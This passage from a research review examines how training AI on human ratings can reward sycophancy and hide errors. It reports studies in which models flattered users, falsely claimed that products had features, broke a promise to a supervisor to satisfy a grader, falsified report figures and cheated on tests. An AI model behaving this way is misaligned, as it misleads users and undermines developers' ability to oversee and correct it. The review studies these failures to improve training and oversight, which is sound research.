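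Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses 9 to 15 percent higher. After receiving them, they also rated themselves 25 to 62 percent more in the right and were 10 to 28 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair.

Whether the flattered participants were worse off depends on who was at fault. In the invented conflicts, an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong, so there was good reason to apologize. Nobody could check who was at fault in the real conflicts. The study also compared endorsing responses with disapproving ones rather than neutral ones, because readers tended to take "neutral" responses as approval.

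Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that users preferred a model's default manner to a more accurate one, but did not reward extra flattery. They gave one model four sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing at almost any cost. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9 percent of the time, the default version 59.6 percent and the most sycophantic version 8.7 percent.

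Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as the four-day workweek with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the most accurate version lower than the default by about 0.8 points for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. They rated the default and the most sycophantic version about equally. A developer following these ratings would have moved away from the most accurate version and could not have told from them that the most sycophantic one gave in to almost any pressure.

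The participants had little chance to notice that difference, because they were discussing matters of opinion rather than questions with known answers. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

People might rate flattering or optimistic advice differently after acting on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings given before and after acting on advice in a simulated shop. A shopper needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three products. Buying a product without the feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product with the feature scored up to 1, with the cheapest such product scoring highest.

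The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given immediately after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. An AI model stood in for the human raters during training. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while the true score fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people.

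| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64 percent | 23 percent |

Judged by immediate ratings alone, the two chatbots were practically identical. The difference appeared only after people learned whether the product met their needs.

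A rater who has to imagine the outcome relies partly on the chatbot's description of the product. In the experiment, a model simulated the outcome from the product's real features, so the chatbot gained nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, as long as the chatbot can't influence its errors. But the outcome here was one checkable fact, available within minutes. A simulator would have far more trouble with advice about changing careers, and Liang and colleagues accept that complicated, multi-stage decisions will need other methods.

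*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgments had actually been distorted, perhaps because some users had come to regret the result. But ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

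The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers. Still, the pattern suggests that even delayed ratings can miss some harms. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice to send an angry message will probably see the reply, but someone who has adopted a false belief may never learn that it is false, however long the developer waits to ask for a rating.

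Two longer studies also found that immediate appeal is a poor guide to later effects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), AI that sought a relationship with users made them feel better during conversations than AI that avoided one. The boost faded over repeated sessions and did not improve long-term wellbeing.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Compared with people who used a neutral model, those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic one became relatively more inclined to ask AI for advice instead of friends and family. The difference was modest, at 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, but it appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Feeling understood accounted for more than half of the difference.

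### Repairs and filters that hide mistakes

Users often correct a model's mistakes before they cause harm, much as the mentors in the hiring example rescued poor hires. Suppose a model drafts 100 emails, 60 are good as they stand, and users fix half of the rest, so 80 good emails go out. With a worse model that produces only 40 good drafts, 70 would still go out. The difference between the models shrinks from 20 good emails to 10, and a developer who judges drafts by the final result will underestimate how much better the first model's drafts are.

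There is little direct evidence of how often this hides rating errors. The closest comes from a second experiment by Naveed and Fain. In it, 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. People advised by the accurate version added about 15 words on average, compared with about 7 for the mildly sycophantic version, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. People's own revisions may have made up for weaker feedback, but it is just as possible that the emails were too easy for the feedback to matter, or that all four versions gave equally useful writing advice. An AI model graded the emails, which adds another source of error.

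People can also value advice that does not change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated the quality of AI advice 3.72 on average and human advice 2.63, but neither kind changed their behavior when money was at stake. If a rater did well after receiving advice that had not changed their behavior, the result would not be evidence that the advice was good.

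Filters cause the same problem. Suppose a model gives 10 dangerous answers in every 1,000 and a safety filter blocks 9 of them. If a mistake in the ratings doubles the number of dangerous answers, users will see 2 in 1,000 instead of 1, and their average rating will hardly change. Even more dangerous answers will reach users if the developer later relaxes the filter because complaints are rare.

This case is hypothetical, and there is little evidence that it happens in practice. It is easier to guard against than its equivalent in hiring, because a developer can count what the filter blocks and store each original answer next to the user's corrected version.

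### What a model learns about its grader

The policy can learn the wrong aim even when the grader is right every time. If the grader always rewards what the developer wants, a policy that aims to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developer intends. The training record can't show which aim the policy learned, just as the waiter's tips couldn't show whether he was a good judge of customers.

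In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, found a way to distinguish the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that did not include safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

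Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool during a programming task, although it needed the tool to finish. The table shows the share of attempts in which each copy broke the promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

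Without the documents, the late version broke its promise close to 87 percent of the time. The documents therefore mainly affected the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty, which mostly kept its promise even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. In a second test, where models could falsify figures in a report, the gap was also much larger late in training.

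The researchers ran a broader comparison using harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions of the models sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices changed little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, so the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to what they had learned about everyone. The trend was clear on some tasks but small or uncertain on others, and the researchers don't know why.

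They also studied a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on tests during training. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

These results apply to human ratings only indirectly, because the grader in the documents was an automatic one for code, and the o3 versions came from one training run that left out the safety training a released model would get. But the results show that a model's behavior can come to depend on what it believes the grader rewards, and that more training can strengthen this dependence. A developer who then tests the model with a similar grader will see good behavior without learning what the model would do if it believed nobody was grading it.

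### Checking approval against quality

One remedy is to reward models for correct answers instead of for raters' opinions of them. When Wen and colleagues did this, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. But the problem returns if the check is too easy, as in their main programming experiment, where wrong programs could pass the automatic test. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes is itself the main cause of grader-seeking, so accurate scoring may correct a model's answers without changing its reasons for giving them.

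Expert audits can cover tasks that a computer can't check. In the approval example, suppose experts examine 100 approved answers from before training and 100 from after it, with enough time to judge each one correctly. On average, they would find about 83 correct answers in the first group and 65 in the second, and an audit of that size would detect the decline about four times in five. The second group has to come from the newly trained model, because the old answers don't contain the new errors. The developer also has to act on the results. OpenAI's testers had noticed something wrong with the GPT-4o update, and the company has since said that it will block launches over such concerns even when user trials look good.

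Delayed ratings are most useful when the consequences of an answer are clear and appear before the model has changed much. If a developer retrains the model every month and the results of its advice take six months to appear, each rating applies to a model that is six versions old. Such a rating can still correct the reward model's scores for kinds of answers that the current model still gives.

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible. To apply the penalty well, the developer still needs to know when a user's belief is false.

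Approval and quality often rise together. In 2022, OpenAI reported that models trained with human ratings gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The improvement from 49 to 72 percent in the corrected reading experiment also came from training on a reward model built from general human preferences. In both cases, the researchers could tell the gain was real because they measured it against known answers.

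Rating-based training therefore seems to work best when the model has the information it needs and the grader can recognize a good answer. The distortions matter most when either condition fails, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Distortion | Learner affected | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes never seen | Rater | Strong that most raters never see outcomes, weak on how much this harms their judgment |
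| Avoidance that preserves early errors | Reward model and policy | Weak: it follows from how training works, but there are few direct measurements |
| Filtered samples | Reward model and developer | Moderate: *CharacterFlywheel* found systematic biases in when users click approval |
| Self-fulfilling approval of flattery | Reward model, policy and developer | Fairly strong: theory, user experiments and the GPT-4o episode agree, but extra flattery doesn't always raise ratings |
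| Self-fulfilling approval of persuasive errors | Rater and developer | Mixed: Wen and colleagues found a large effect, but in a faulty training setup |
| Training cases in which grader and developer never disagree | Policy | Moderate: large effects in one o3 training run, with mixed results on some tasks |
| Repairs and filters that hide errors | Developer | Weak: mostly reasoning by analogy |
| Delay | Rater and developer | Moderate: clear in the simulated shop of Liang and colleagues, less so for advice with distant consequences |
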